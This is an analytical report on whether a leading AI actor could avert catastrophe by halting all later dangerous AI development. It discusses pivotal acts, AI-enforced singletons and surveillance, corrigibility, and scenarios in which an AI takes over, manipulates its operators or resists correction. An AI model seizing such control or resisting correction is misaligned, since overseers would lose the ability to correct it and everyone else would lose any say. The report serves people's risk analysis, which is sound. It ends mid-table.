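# Could a well-meaning leader in AI prevent catastrophe by stopping all later dangerous development?

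## The claim and the conditions it depends on

Some people who think about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that whoever first holds decisively superior AI will use it to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. In this report, doing so counts as early stabilization if it happens before a catastrophe and prevents all later dangerous development. The leading actor is the company, state, coalition or AI system that first holds decisively superior AI. Catastrophe here means an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. Philosophers dispute how much the second half of that definition covers, which matters a good deal if the loss consists in rule by a single actor. Anyone who has estimated the chance of AI catastrophe without considering early stabilization may have to lower that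 estimate. The size of the reduction depends on several conditions, most of which are open to doubt.

### The argument from many routes

One argument for a high estimate of AI risk starts from the many ways things could go wrong. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts hypothetical events in which AI kills all or almost all humans into five pathways, according to who intended the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or no one. Humanity has to avoid all five to survive, which Critch and Tsimerman call a tautology. Sotala's book chapter on "disjunctive" AI risk (meaning that any one of several failures is enough) adds more possibilities by varying how an AI becomes dangerously capable, how it gains autonomy, when it turns against humanity and how many AIs there are.

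Suppose, for illustration, that five routes each have an independent 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of escaping all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance of catastrophe. With twenty such routes, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 88 per cent.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2022), listed what has to go right for humanity to survive in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. The state of the world has to allow a rescue, researchers have to solve the technical problem in time, and the first organization to build AGI has to be able to tell a real solution from a fake one while under great pressure. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at above 90 per cent, counting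 only AI that pursues the wrong goals and not deliberate misuse.

Both versions assume that the routes to catastrophe are independent, but real routes share causes. So8res concedes that his conditions for survival are correlated, mostly through humanity's general level of competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. A commenter, titotal, objected that the model never states its premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the premise by pointing to AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook some 2,500 years of human thought about the game of Go in roughly 72 hours of playing against itself. He granted that this is a hint, not proof, which seems right, since Go has fixed rules and no physical world to deal with.

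Even if the routes to AI catastrophe are numerous and mostly fatal, a single development could block all of them. This would be a common-mode defeater, the hopeful counterpart of what engineers call a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards together, as when a flood disables a pump and all of its backups. If a common-mode defeater arrives in time with probability *d*, the chance of catastrophe cannot exceed 1 − *d*, however many routes there are. With *d* at one half, the twenty routes above give a 44 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a thousand routes give just under 50 per cent. Similarly, by So8res's own reasoning, his estimate of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many further problems he lists.

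Early stabilization might prevent catastrophe because it would remove the later states, institutions, individuals and rogue systems on which most of Critch and Tsimerman's pathways depend. But the leading actor would remain, and much of the difficulty lies in that actor's own intentions, accidents and AI systems.

### The card that stops the deal

Contributors to LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate, compare AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Most cards stand for ordinary systems, such as a chess program, a voice assistant or a system that trades shares. A few are aces, which stand for superintelligences, AIs that greatly exceed human ability in virtually all domains that matter. A red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a disastrous one. The dealer keeps turning cards until an ace comes up or some other card ends the deal. Ordinary cards don't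 settle the outcome, however impressive the systems they stand for, because research continues and produces stronger ones.

Early stabilization is the Joker in this deck, a card that is not an ace and that permanently prevents anyone from drawing one. A card that slows the deal by 1 per cent does not qualify, and neither does one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent, though that would be desirable. If a card raised the share of red among the aces from 10 to 90 per cent, the deal would continue with very different odds. LessWrong uses the term "pivotal act" for a good event of that size, one that decisively settles a win or drastically raises the chance of one. Early stabilization, when it goes well, is one of several kinds of pivotal act.

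To stop others from building dangerous AI, a leading actor may first need an AI that is nearly as dangerous itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no AI that is safe because it is weak would be strong enough to prevent others from building a deadly one.

A well-meaning leader must also gain control before the first catastrophe, and there is reason to think that destruction is easier to achieve than control. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean an advantage in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction, since it may require safety from every existing or future attack. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual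 highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, used "major strategic advantage" for a lesser advantage that is enough to put human society at catastrophic risk. A rival or a runaway system could gain this lesser advantage while the leader is still working towards a decisive one.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a leader might block others' development predates *Superintelligence*. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote up remarks he had first published in 2002 about a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world government, whether democratic or dictatorial, or a machine that enforced a few background conditions and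 otherwise interfered so little that people hardly noticed it. Bostrom thought one could plausibly arise if a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology gave one agency a decisive lead, which it could then use to prevent others from catching up.

A decisive strategic advantage is a capacity that its holder might use to create a singleton. Early stabilization may need less than a full singleton. An actor that could reliably stop dangerous AI projects everywhere but had no control over taxation would not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, but it might still achieve stabilization.

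*Superintelligence* discusses whether the holder of such an advantage would use it. According to *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine account of the argument in Dialogue Review, Bostrom holds that many of the things that restrain people in that position would not restrain an artificial system. For example, people hesitate to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. If he is right, the chance that a leader acts depends heavily on whether the leader is a government or a machine.

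In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leading actor is able to destroy the world, he says, five other actors will be able to as well. While only a few actors have AGI, they must therefore carry out a "pivotal act" that prevents the rest from building a deadly system. He asserts the two years and the five actors without deriving them, and the pressure to act would be lower if the gap were longer or fewer actors followed. By "must", he means that survival requires such an act, and he thinks humanity is not on course to achieve it. People who are reassured by the prospect of early stabilization treat this requirement as a forecast, which needs separate support.

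### Who might lead, and what counts as imposing a halt

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects expert statements and identifies a school that makes the forecast, or at least the first half of it. The paper calls this school's view the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI begins to do the work of AI research, so a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader uses the lead to build weapons and defences that leave its opponents helpless, and can then forcibly stop every other AI programme, by threat or by attack. The doctrine assumes that the operators keep control of their AI throughout. Because the paper is a survey of opinion, it shows that serious people expect this sequence, but it is much weaker evidence that the sequence would happen.

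The leading actor could be a company, a state, a coalition of states or an AI system. Amadori and colleagues listed OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Meta and Alibaba among the companies that had declared an aim of this sort. The proponents they quote hope the United States will lead, and they consider China a serious contender. Some of them would prefer a coalition of democracies. If an AI system led and acted for itself, the people who built it would have no further part in the decision.

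A worldwide halt that governments freely agreed to would block the same routes. It would also be a common-mode defeater, but it doesn't require a decisive lead, so its probability should be estimated separately to avoid double counting. An agreed halt can be hard to distinguish from an imposed one. Some proponents of the dominance doctrine imagine that the winning coalition would use diplomatic pressure to bring the others into a non-proliferation regime, and that the others would then sign a treaty, nominally by choice, because they had already lost. A workable test is whether they would have signed if nobody had been far ahead. If not, the halt is imposed, even if it takes the form of a treaty.

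Yudkowsky doubts that voluntary restraint by the powerful would do more than delay catastrophe, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. The same objection applies to a halt by force. If a leader destroyed every rival data centre but algorithms kept improving, it would face weaker and weaker challengers, because they would need less and less computing power.

### Five conditions

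Early stabilization can prevent catastrophe only if five things are true, and it helps to judge each one assuming the earlier ones hold.

- L, a decisive lead: one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage before any catastrophe has happened.
- K, control and competence: that actor's AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, and the actor is able to carry out an operation of this size.
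- A, the decision to act: the actor chooses to stop everyone else's dangerous development.
- W, an intervention that works: it stops such development everywhere, for as long as the danger lasts.
- N, no catastrophe in the result: the world that follows is not itself an existential catastrophe.

Write D for the event that all five hold. Then

P(D) = P(L) × P(K) × P(A) × P(W) × P(N),

where every factor after the first is shorthand for a conditional probability. P(A), for instance, is the chance that the actor acts given that it has both the lead and control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lays out the possible outcomes of AI in a similar way, as branches whose probabilities multiply.

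If D happens, there is no AI catastrophe, because W rules out a later one from anybody else and N rules out one from the leader. The probability of catastrophe is therefore at most 1 − P(D). It could be lower, since humanity might also escape through a voluntary agreement, because alignment proves easy, or because nobody manages to build superintelligence.

As an invented example, the five factors could be 0.3 for the lead, 0.5 for control, 0.4 for the decision, 0.6 for an intervention that works and 0.5 for an acceptable result. None of these looks hopeless alone, but their product is 0.018, which lowers the ceiling on catastrophe from 100 per cent to 98.2 per cent. To lower it to 50 per cent, the factors would have to average about 87 per cent.

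A product this small should arouse some suspicion, because splitting an event into many stages and giving each a middling probability can make almost anything look improbable. This error is known as the multiple-stage fallacy (So8res asks whether he has made the opposite error). Avoiding it requires estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. An organization that has gained a decisive lead over the whole world is probably more competent than the average AI developer, so P(K) should be higher than it would be for AI developers in general. If each factor is 0.8, the product is 0.33, eighteen times the earlier figure. Most of the disagreement about early stabilization is about where the five factors lie between such numbers.

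### Where benevolence comes in

The leader's good intentions are not a separate factor because they already affect two of the five. The danger may move a well-meaning leader to act, or scruples about forcing its will on everyone else may hold it back (A). A well-meaning leader is also more likely to leave a world worth having (N). Alignment alone does not ensure such a world, since an aligned AI serves bad intentions as reliably as good ones.

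This produces a selection effect. Suppose that half of all possible leaders mean well, and that they act with probability 0.3 and achieve an acceptable result with probability 0.8. The other half act with probability 0.5 and achieve an acceptable result with probability 0.2. Across all leaders, P(A) is 0.4 and the plain average for N is 0.5, as in the invented case above. But only 37.5 per cent of the leaders who act mean well, so the correct value for P(N) is 0.425, assuming that both kinds are equally good at making the intervention work. If well-meaning leaders were more likely to act than the others, P(N) would be above 0.5.

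The most common error is to count every stabilization as a rescue, which amounts to setting P(N) at 1. In the invented case, the chance that some actor successfully shuts down all later dangerous development is 0.036, and half of that consists of outcomes that are themselves catastrophes. The word "pivotal" encourages the mistake. It once covered good and bad events alike, but by late 2021 researchers had narrowed it to the good ones, so anyone who calls a planned seizure of control a pivotal act has already assumed that it will turn out well. LessWrong describes the Joker more carefully, as astronomically significant and "not necessarily good".

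A bad outcome doesn't require bad intentions either. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a path to doom in which the AI that takes over is aligned. For example, rapid growth leads to severe climate change, people see that they need to change course, and the AI resists because it is still pursuing the objective that suited them earlier. Bostrom pointed out in his 2005 note that a world of many states has some checks on failures of this kind. A badly run state loses people to emigration, picks up ideas from more successful neighbours, and may eventually be overtaken or invaded. These checks don't apply to a singleton, because it has no neighbours.

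## Limited interventions that might be enough

Whether early stabilization is feasible depends on what the leader would do. The proposals range from a single sweeping operation against other people's hardware to giving researchers more time to think, and they require very different things from the leader's AI.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market doesn't qualify, because the alignment problem would be just as unsolved the next day. Researchers used to apply the term to disasters too, but stopped because they kept needing a separate term for actions that secure a good outcome. Arbital now uses "astronomically significant events" to cover both.

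Arbital describes "pivotal act" as a guarded term, meaning that its users refuse to stretch it because they expect people to try. For example, suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and an applicant wants to write about robotic cars putting truckers out of work because they are sure they can finish that paper. The applicant argues that unemployment could slow economic growth, which could make countries more hostile and so make an AI arms race harder to avoid. Each step may be true, but truckers' jobs are one of a great many influences on growth, so their effect on the risk of an arms race is too small to count as a pivotal act, which has to make a large difference by itself.

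It is more tempting to stretch the term "pivotal act" to include delay. Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, complained that people were applying it to things that delay AGI for a few years or decades. Someone estimating the chance of early stabilization could make the same mistake by counting every law that slows a laboratory as a minor case of stabilization.

But the definition is hard to apply. Nobody can observe an act's effects a billion years ahead, so in practice people ask whether it would settle the contest or drastically raise the chance of winning, and Arbital doesn't specify how large a rise counts as drastic. Its candidates include making some people significantly smarter than anyone alive today, running human minds as software at something closer to an AI's speed, and preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences. Only the last is early stabilization,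 and Arbital adds that "in the nice case" the prevention would be temporary and the collateral damage acceptable. Arbital lists a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies only as a borderline case. It doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that monitoring holds off the danger without solving the alignment problem.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

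In Arbital's most detailed example, an AI can build molecular machinery, but its designers have restricted it from modelling human minds in much detail. It understands an instruction to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed, and it finds a way to do so without simulating whole brains as tests. The leader then uses the device to upload fifty researchers, running their minds as software at 10,000 times normal speed.

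In one calendar year, the team gains 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 researcher-years. Each member gets 10,000 years of working time, so a century of thought takes less than four days. Half a million ordinary researchers could supply the same total in a year, but they could not work through as long a chain of ideas in which each idea depends on the last. Arbital stresses this serial, unrushed work because otherwise the team would have to solve alignment at the same speed as its competitors, with little time to check its answers.

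The uploaded researchers might fail to solve the problem, and uploading them doesn't stop anyone else from developing dangerous AI. If a rival is three months from causing a disaster, each researcher has 2,500 subjective years to find a solution, but someone must then stop the rival or persuade it to use the solution.

Another limit, which Arbital doesn't discuss, is that experiments in the outside world would not speed up along with the researchers. A week-long experiment would take about 190 years of their time, and training an AI system for a month would take more than 800 years unless their computers were faster too. The half a million researcher-years would therefore help a great deal if alignment mostly needs theory and careful checking, but much less if it mostly needs trial and error with real systems.

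### The plan that needs the least dangerous thinking

Yudkowsky proposed in LessWrong's *Minimality principle* (2017) that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the AGIs built soon after it from destroying the world. He measures danger by the kinds of thinking the plan requires of the AI, so the safest plan may involve more alarming physical actions than the alternatives. The rule also applies to how the AI thinks. Searching for strategies across every field of knowledge at once is more dangerous than searching within one field, so a cautious design would make the broader searches rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to permit each one and check its results.

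In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested asking the AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this was worse than an operation against other people's computers, even though the AI would only be producing ideas, because an AI that solves alignment has to be good at writing AI code and at modelling human psychology in great detail. It would need those same abilities to improve itself or manipulate its operators. He would rather have an AI that engineers very small machines, which he also regards as lethally dangerous, though less so. He expected a workable design to consist mostly of keeping the AI away from dangerous subjects, with a small part devoted to letting it think about one of them without producing a plan that kills everyone.

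Ngo doubted that a system able to understand the world must also have the drive to act on it. He suggested that a system trained mainly to make predictions might lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals, so it could answer questions fairly safely even if it were highly intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that every output has effects in the world, and that some abilities share too much to be learned separately. For example, a system trained to drive red cars very well would also be able to drive blue ones.

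If Ngo is right, asking for research may be the minimal plan. He and Yudkowsky did not settle the point, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had little success explaining what he thinks the abilities have in common. The minimality rule holds either way, but nobody can use it to rank plans without knowing which kinds of thinking are dangerous.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares similarly recommends giving the first AGI systems simple, limited goals that end the period of acute risk, then handing the future over to some process that can reliably work out what to aim for. He considers it prohibitively difficult to have the first AGI work out and pursue what humanity values, which is roughly what a sovereign AI (one that pursues broad goals on its own judgement) would do.

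### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky has long used an imaginary task to show how capable a limited AI would need to be. The AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Soares explains what each part tests. Copying a strawberry that closely requires a highly capable AI, since nobody today knows how to do it. If the AI does this when it could have done something else, its makers have shown that they can direct it. If it then stops, it is probably "corrigible", meaning that it accepts limits, correction and being shut down.

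The strawberry task is a useful example because it shows that a modest goal can require a very powerful AI. No one needs the strawberries, but an AI that could do the task would have a command of biology and engineering far beyond ours, and could presumably use it to do a great deal of harm. People who assume that a limited intervention needs only a limited AI tend to miss this.

The strawberry test is less convincing as a measure of how much alignment a rescue needs, and it may be too strict. An AI that cared about people might well refuse to stop at the assigned task while people it could save were dying, so it could fail the test because its values were good. The requirement to do "nothing else" is also hard to define, since the AI has to get its materials and energy from somewhere. A leader whose AI could not pass the test might still be able to carry out a useful intervention.

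### Why a weak act may not exist

Ideally, a careful leader would use an AI that is too weak to be dangerous but can still help stop every rival. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that no AI would meet both conditions. A very weak system is safe, but building one doesn't stop another laboratory from building something deadly a few months later. If people could stop all such laboratories themselves, they would not need to wait for AI. They can't, he says, because the other actors don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. The leader must therefore rely on an AI that can work out things that people could not. Weakness would not make such an AI safe, so its makers would have to design it to be safe, much as engineers design a nuclear reactor not to melt down.

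His standard illustration is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He uses it as a mild overestimate of the power required, not as a proposal, and considers it a poor plan because the AI would have to operate in the complicated open world. He told Ngo that he had an easier act in mind, which he did not describe, and that every sufficient act he knew of was outside the range of politically acceptable ideas. His position is hard to check because no one else can examine the act he thinks most feasible.

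Systems that prove mathematical theorems are the best test of the argument, because they might be both narrow and very powerful. Yudkowsky said that if such a system could save the world, building it would become the obvious line of research. He imagined aliens who promise an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of one hard conjecture, and thought a system that had memorized a vast number of shallow patterns might then be enough. In reality, nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would stop a rival project.

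In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo expected people to find increasingly clever ways to make narrow systems do more scientific work. Yudkowsky replied that inventing a new field of engineering requires new concepts and new questions, and that a system that could produce them would probably also notice that humans exist. But he could not absolutely rule out a machine that does science with 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. Such a machine would weaken his argument considerably, because a leader could then develop the new engineering without building the dangerous kind of mind.

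Yudkowsky reports that people have searched for a weak act without finding one, and he infers that only a superhuman intelligence could do what people cannot do now. The inference is open to doubt because some of the obstacles are political. Several large governments acting together could probably already halt most production of advanced chips if they wanted to. His argument is much stronger for one actor facing unwilling equals, which is the case that matters for early stabilization by a single leader. It implies that such a leader cannot get around condition K by choosing a modest goal, because the AI must still be aligned at a dangerous level of ability.

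### Limits that many actors enforce

Ngo's alternative was to limit and track the computing power used to train AI. He pointed out that nuclear arms control would have been hard to imagine in the 1930s, when a pessimist might have predicted that anyone would be able to build a bomb in a back yard within thirty years of the first one. Once people understood how countries enrich uranium, they could design controls around it, and Ngo expected that learning more about how AI develops would make similar controls possible.

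Yudkowsky answered that treaties against biological weapons had failed. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the conversation, blamed the lack of verification, which the great powers had left out because they did not care much about such weapons. Nuclear and chemical treaties did include verification, and he thought it worked. He suggested that the likely AI equivalent of the biological weapons treaties is a statement of safety principles that everyone signs and nobody enforces, and Yudkowsky found this very plausible.

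The exchange makes controls seem more feasible than Yudkowsky's argument does, but Ngo granted that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is much more useful. Better algorithms would also weaken such controls, as they would any halt that relies on hardware. Controls that governments adopted freely would count as a voluntary halt.

Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, accepts that no weak single act exists and concludes that no single actor should attempt one. He also argues that merely intending such an act does harm. He distinguishes the outcome that makes the world safe from the way people reach it. His example is an "immune system" for AI, consisting of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that physically shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the whole system,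 but a "pivotal process" if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. Critch thinks the process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece. He also thinks it is more practical, though he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

In the comments, Yudkowsky asked how the operators would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that a vague plan can't be compared with a concrete one. This is a fair objection to the example. Spreading the work across many institutions avoids the problem of unwilling equals only if nearly everyone is willing, and those who refused would still face coercion.

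Another exchange under the post was about whether anyone could build the detector. One commenter who knew about computer security argued that engineers can already make systems that are practically impossible to hack, if those systems do one fixed job and never run outside code. The reply was that a detector of rogue AI can't be that simple, because it must process a lot of complicated data and needs regular updates, so a superhuman hacker could probably get into it. If so, a pivotal process also needs strong and trustworthy AI, although it would use that AI for defence and could introduce it gradually.

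Speed is another difficulty. Yudkowsky guessed in his first conversation with Ngo that, even in the best case, the period when only a very few actors had AGI would last between three months and two years. International institutions rarely agree on difficult measures that quickly, let alone put them in place. A pivotal process would probably have to be well under way before anybody had a decisive lead.

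### How much time an act buys

A single blow against rivals leaves their knowledge intact, and they can rebuild. Suppose that their effective computing power, meaning the number of their chips multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms, grows by a factor *g* each year. If the leader's act leaves them with a fraction *f* of their chips, it sets them back by

ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*) years.

If the stock of chips grows fourfold a year, an invented figure, destroying 90 per cent of rivals' chips delays them by about 1.7 years, destroying 99 per cent by 3.3 years, and destroying 99.9 per cent by 5 years. Each further tenfold reduction adds the same 1.7 years, although the last few chips are presumably the hardest to find. Rivals would recover more slowly if they had also lost the factories, and faster if their governments responded by funding emergency programmes.

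The value of such a delay depends on how the leader uses it. The fifty uploads would each experience about 33,000 years in the 3.3 years that ordinary researchers would have. Even after stopping every rival, the leader may face pressure from allies who want more powerful AI for medicine or defence before anyone knows how to build it safely.

Anyone judging a proposed intervention can ask four questions about it.

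- Capability needed: what must the AI be able to do, and which dangerous subjects must it think about?
- Time bought: how long would the most capable remaining rival take to recover, allowing for better algorithms?
- Harm to others: what would the act do to people who did not consent to it, including if it failed halfway?
- Use of the time: what must somebody finish before the time runs out, and is it likely to take that long or longer?

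The third question needs to be asked explicitly because some people who think about pivotal acts use a very low standard of safety. Soares is willing to call an AGI "safe" if it has less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. That standard makes sense for someone who thinks extinction is otherwise nearly certain, but if the risk is 10 per cent, as others believe, an act that only just met the standard could easily be worse than doing nothing.

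Rough answers for five of the interventions are as follows.

| Intervention | Capability needed | Time bought | Harm to others | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading fifty researchers | Advanced engineering by an AI that avoids studying minds | No delay to rivals, but thousands of years of thought | Little at first; the uploads might become a power themselves | Solve alignment before a rival causes a disaster |
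| Destroying AI chips worldwide | Superhuman engineering in the open world | Probably a few years | Severe economic damage and a risk of war | Solve alignment, or set up lasting control |
| Making some people much smarter | New biology, perhaps without AGI | None; it probably needs decades of delay first | Mostly to the people who undergo it | Something else must hold rivals back |
| A defence network built by many institutions | Reliable detection of rogue AI | As long as the detectors keep up | False alarms, and coercion of countries that refuse | Keep improving the detectors, or solve alignment |
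| Verified limits on computing power | Inspection and broad agreement | Until better algorithms get around the limit | Lost benefits of AI, and penalties for violators | Tighten the limit, or solve alignment |

Four of the five interventions in the table leave alignment for somebody to solve later, and the fifth, making people smarter, does so indirectly. Condition W requires that dangerous development stay stopped for as long as the danger lasts, so whether it is met depends as much on how long alignment takes as on the intervention. If an intervention stops dangerous development for three years and solving alignment takes ten, the leader has to act again, perhaps several times, and it can do that only while it keeps its lead.

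## Plans for lasting control over AI development

A leader could set up continuing control over AI development so that it would not have to keep striking its rivals. Some proposals give that control to an AI, and others to governments assisted by AI. The proposals also differ in what the controllers would have to monitor, what force they could use, and when, if ever, they would give up control.

### Acting on humanity's idealized wishes

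The most ambitious proposal is a sovereign AI that pursues what humanity would want on reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that the AI should predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be and had grown up further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agree.

He explains "volition" with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes it is there. His volition is for box B, even though he decided on box A. The AI would make the same kind of correction on much harder questions, including moral ones that nobody has thought to ask, by modelling people's minds in detail. It would weigh how strong and consistent a wish is as well as how many people have it, so 10 per cent of humanity with a strong, clear wish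 might outweigh 60 per cent with a weak, confused one.

Everyone alive would therefore have some influence, through a prediction of their wishes rather than a vote. Yudkowsky doesn't describe how the AI would deal with rival projects. Presumably almost everyone's idealized wishes would include not being killed by somebody else's AI, so Yudkowsky's AI would monitor whatever it had to in order to prevent that, and no human force could overrule it. He intended the design only as a starting point. If humanity's idealized wishes were against being governed in this way, the AI would replace itself or shut down. He also expected direct voting to take over as people became wise enough for it, but he set no date, and the AI's own predictions would determine when people were ready.

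The main difficulty is technical. Yudkowsky thought it relatively straightforward, in theory, to make an AI keep a well-specified goal while it rewrites itself. He wrote that the hard part is designing a framework for that goal that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The designers' intentions make no difference to the outcome until someone solves this problem.

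Even if the technical problem were solved, the programmers would have to decide whose minds count and how to combine their wishes before the AI could tell them what humanity thinks of those choices. Yudkowsky conceded that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final answers, each the best by its own standard. The answer is also hard to check. He considered a "Last Judge", a person who would see the predicted outcome and say only yes or no, but he pointed out that someone from 1800 might have been horrified by the America of 2000, including by some of its moral progress. The judge could therefore mistake an improvement for a disaster and veto it.

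In its favour, the proposal gives nobody a special reason to fight over who builds the AI, as long as they believe the builders will follow it. If terrorists were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future, Yudkowsky would advise them to include everyone's wishes and allow for their own mistakes, so he thinks he should do the same.

### A nanny with a 200-year term

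In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) thought Yudkowsky's proposal was far beyond foreseeable science and suggested a temporary guardian instead. This "AI nanny" would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work, helping to end disease and scarcity, and handing over the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly altering its own intelligence, or doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

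The nanny would make day-to-day decisions, but its designers would choose its goals. Goertzel thought either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would install it together. He preferred an open, international and democratic project, partly because people who suspected the developers of keeping a secret override might capture and torture them to get it.

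Goertzel argues that a nanny AI is easier to build than a fully "Friendly" superintelligence because it doesn't have to keep its goals through repeated self-improvement. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that making a nanny safe would require solving most or all of the same problems as making a Friendly superintelligence. Goertzel's own description supports them. He calls the nanny only mildly superhuman, but suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. If a system that capable misunderstood its goals, people would have little chance of correcting it. Goertzel included a goal of listening to people who think it has misunderstood, but he admits that it could misunderstand that goal too.

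Two of the nanny's goals could also conflict if most people came to want a technology that it considered a threat. It would have a mandate to prevent the technology and an inhibition against doing what most people oppose, and Goertzel doesn't say which should take priority.

The nanny's control could last longer than 200 years. Goertzel suggested launching it again for another couple of centuries if nobody had found a safe way forward by then. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), he also allowed for a nanny that prevents the development of far superhuman AI forever. If researchers found a safe way forward after 20 years, they would still have to wait the other 180. He wrote only "Oops" about the possibility that someone would notice a fatal flaw just after the launch.

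### Policing individuals and overruling states

Governments might be able to exercise lasting control without handing it over to an AI. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or grey, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will eventually become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

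In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing forbidden things, the world can't reliably solve problems that require states to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. A world could therefore be vulnerable in his sense without facing an existential catastrophe. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

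Changing people's motives would not help much. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might reduce the risk from a weapon that is easy to make by only 5 or 10 per cent, since the rest could still use it. He concludes that a general solution needs extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings and passes anything suspicious to officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. At about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output.

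National authorities could do the policing, while a global institution made sure that every state took part. Bostrom notes that, for his hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose the scheme in an emergency would also be enough. Control imposed this way would be a form of early stabilization. It could end once there was cheap protection against the dangerous technology, but Bostrom allows that such protection may be impossible, which would make the vulnerability permanent.

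Bostrom discusses many technologies and mentions AI only as one possible source of danger between states. As long as dangerous AI needs enormous data centres, only states and large companies can build it, so the problem is mostly one of global governance. If a small group could eventually build it with ordinary equipment, the problem would become one of policing individuals.

### Controlling chips, data and models

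A leader could try to avoid both a ruling AI and universal surveillance by controlling only what dangerous AI development requires. It would register advanced chips, inspect data centres and forbid training runs above a certain size. It could also restrict access to large training datasets and the files that contain finished models, though these are much easier to copy than chips. The leading government or coalition would set the limits and enforce them with embargoes, sabotage or military force. Control would end when developers could show that more powerful systems were safe, but the leader would judge the evidence and have an interest in finding it insufficient.

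Such a regime requires less from AI than a nanny does, because people would make the decisions and AI would mostly help to find violations. But it depends on a human government staying stable. Amadori and colleagues point out that a state that wins an AI race may not be able to stay stable internally. A coup or a disputed succession could put the inspectors under someone with very different aims, or leave nobody in charge of them.

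### Why enforcement has to reach further

Yudkowsky complained in 2004 that "Moore's Law keeps lowering the bar", meaning that cheaper computing lets less skilled people build something deadly. Better algorithms lower it further. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Monitoring therefore has to expand over time or start out broad.

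The rate is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that estimates differ by an order of magnitude, and lists one of 3.22 times a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today (an invented figure) and the chips themselves don't improve, the number needed would fall as follows.

| Years from now | Gain of 1.54 times a year | Gain of 3.22 times a year | Gain of 6.75 times a year |
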